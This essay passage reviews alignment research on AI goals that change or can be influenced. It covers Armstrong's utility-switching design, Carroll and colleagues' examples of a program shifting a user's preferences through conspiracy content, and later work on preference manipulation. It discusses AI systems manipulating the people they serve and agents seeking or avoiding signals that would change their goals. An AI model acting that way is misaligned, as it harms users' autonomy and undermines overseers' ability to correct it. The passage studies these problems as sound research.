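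### Changing goals without a right answer

Armstrong's 2015 paper also describes a design in which a signal changes the agent's goal rather than helping the agent learn it. The agent has one utility function, u, until it receives the signal, and another, v, afterwards. To stop it from seeking or avoiding the signal, its designers adjust its score at the switch. They subtract the utility it expects under v and add the utility it would have expected under u had the signal failed. If the agent expects 1 from making tea under u and 10 from making coffee under v, its expected score after the switch is 10 − 10 + 1 = 1, the same as if it had stayed with tea.

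This agent doesn't manipulate its teachers, but it plans badly. Before the switch, it acts as if it will keep its present goal forever, even when it knows it won't. In the Russian's place, it would act exactly like the naive planner. Armstrong acknowledges that it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that there is a single right goal. The paper is about AI programs that serve people whose preferences change, partly because of the programs. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order some. Like the Russian's wife, the assistant has to choose between an earlier instruction and a later one that contradicts it.

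The model has an outside state s and a "cognitive state" θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates things. An action can change both, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best by the reward function of every θ the person could reach. In the main example, a program can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he rates each exposure at −100, but after one exposure he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each at 100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, three exposures in a row are worse than that by his original ratings (−300) and better by his later ones (300).

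| Whose ratings count | Value of three exposures |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 |
| Bob's at each moment | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 |

Carroll and colleagues assume that the program knows all the reward functions and how its actions would change them. The program has nothing left to learn, yet it still isn't clear what it should do. In the drinks example, by contrast, a better source of information could have told the agent which drink was right.

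Adding θ to the state doesn't settle which of Bob's evaluations to use. Each combination of what Bob is like and what the program shows him could then have a single fixed value, but someone would have to decide whether the first exposure should get the −100 that Bob gives it at the time or the 100 he gives it later. The table's three rows are three ways of making that decision. It can't be made from the mathematics alone because, as Carroll and colleagues note, the same structure can also describe influence that seems desirable. If the program plays symphonies to a man who finds them dull at first, the numbers could be the same, and many people would want the program to continue.

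Judging by the person's initial values can have bad results, even though it gives the program no credit for changing them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life once he had it. By his initial values, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one, although this changes his values and leaves him miserable.

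They compare eight such objectives and find that each can either lead to undesirable influence or make the program too cautious. Their own most careful proposal allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reachable reward function. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved under one reward function without becoming worse under another. This guarantees that no earlier or later self is worse off than if the program had done nothing, but often the only policy that passes is to do nothing. If we apply the rule to the prospective mother and count remaining childless as doing nothing, it forbids her to have a child, however much her later self would gain, because she now rates that life below a childless one.

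The model also doesn't distinguish learning from a change in values, because a cognitive state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Bob may have a new desire, or he may have the same desires and a new false belief. Carroll and colleagues can leave this open because they ask whose evaluation should count, but a program designed to correct Bob's mistakes without overriding his values would have to distinguish the two cases.

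### When the question affects the answer

Later work mostly accepts that preferences change but disagrees about what follows. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) argues that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, should be a dynamic and social process without a fixed target. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people's moral preferences over time, asks which preferences an AI should follow when they change. Someone who answers a moral question differently a month later may have learned something or changed her values. The study adds a possibility that the two-teacher example leaves out, which is that she answered unreliably. It also finds that methods based on people's choices are poor at showing how and why their preferences changed. The same difficulty arose with the woman who refused mushrooms in March and ordered them in June.

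Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and deny that preferences generally exist before anyone asks about them. They propose to govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time so that, among other things, people would endorse the changes on reflection and the changes don't result from manipulation. They focus on the process that produces preferences rather than the preferences themselves, much as Armstrong and colleagues did for artificial agents. But the choice that Carroll and colleagues identified remains, because Alice might endorse a change on reflection afterwards that she would have rejected on reflection before.

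Their evidence includes the finding that people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the probabilities are identical. An agent that takes people's answers as its goal, and can choose how to word the question, is again choosing between two teachers. It could become uninfluenceable by always using the same wording. The agent may learn a real fact from the patient's answer to each wording, but it won't learn from either answer which wording it should have used.
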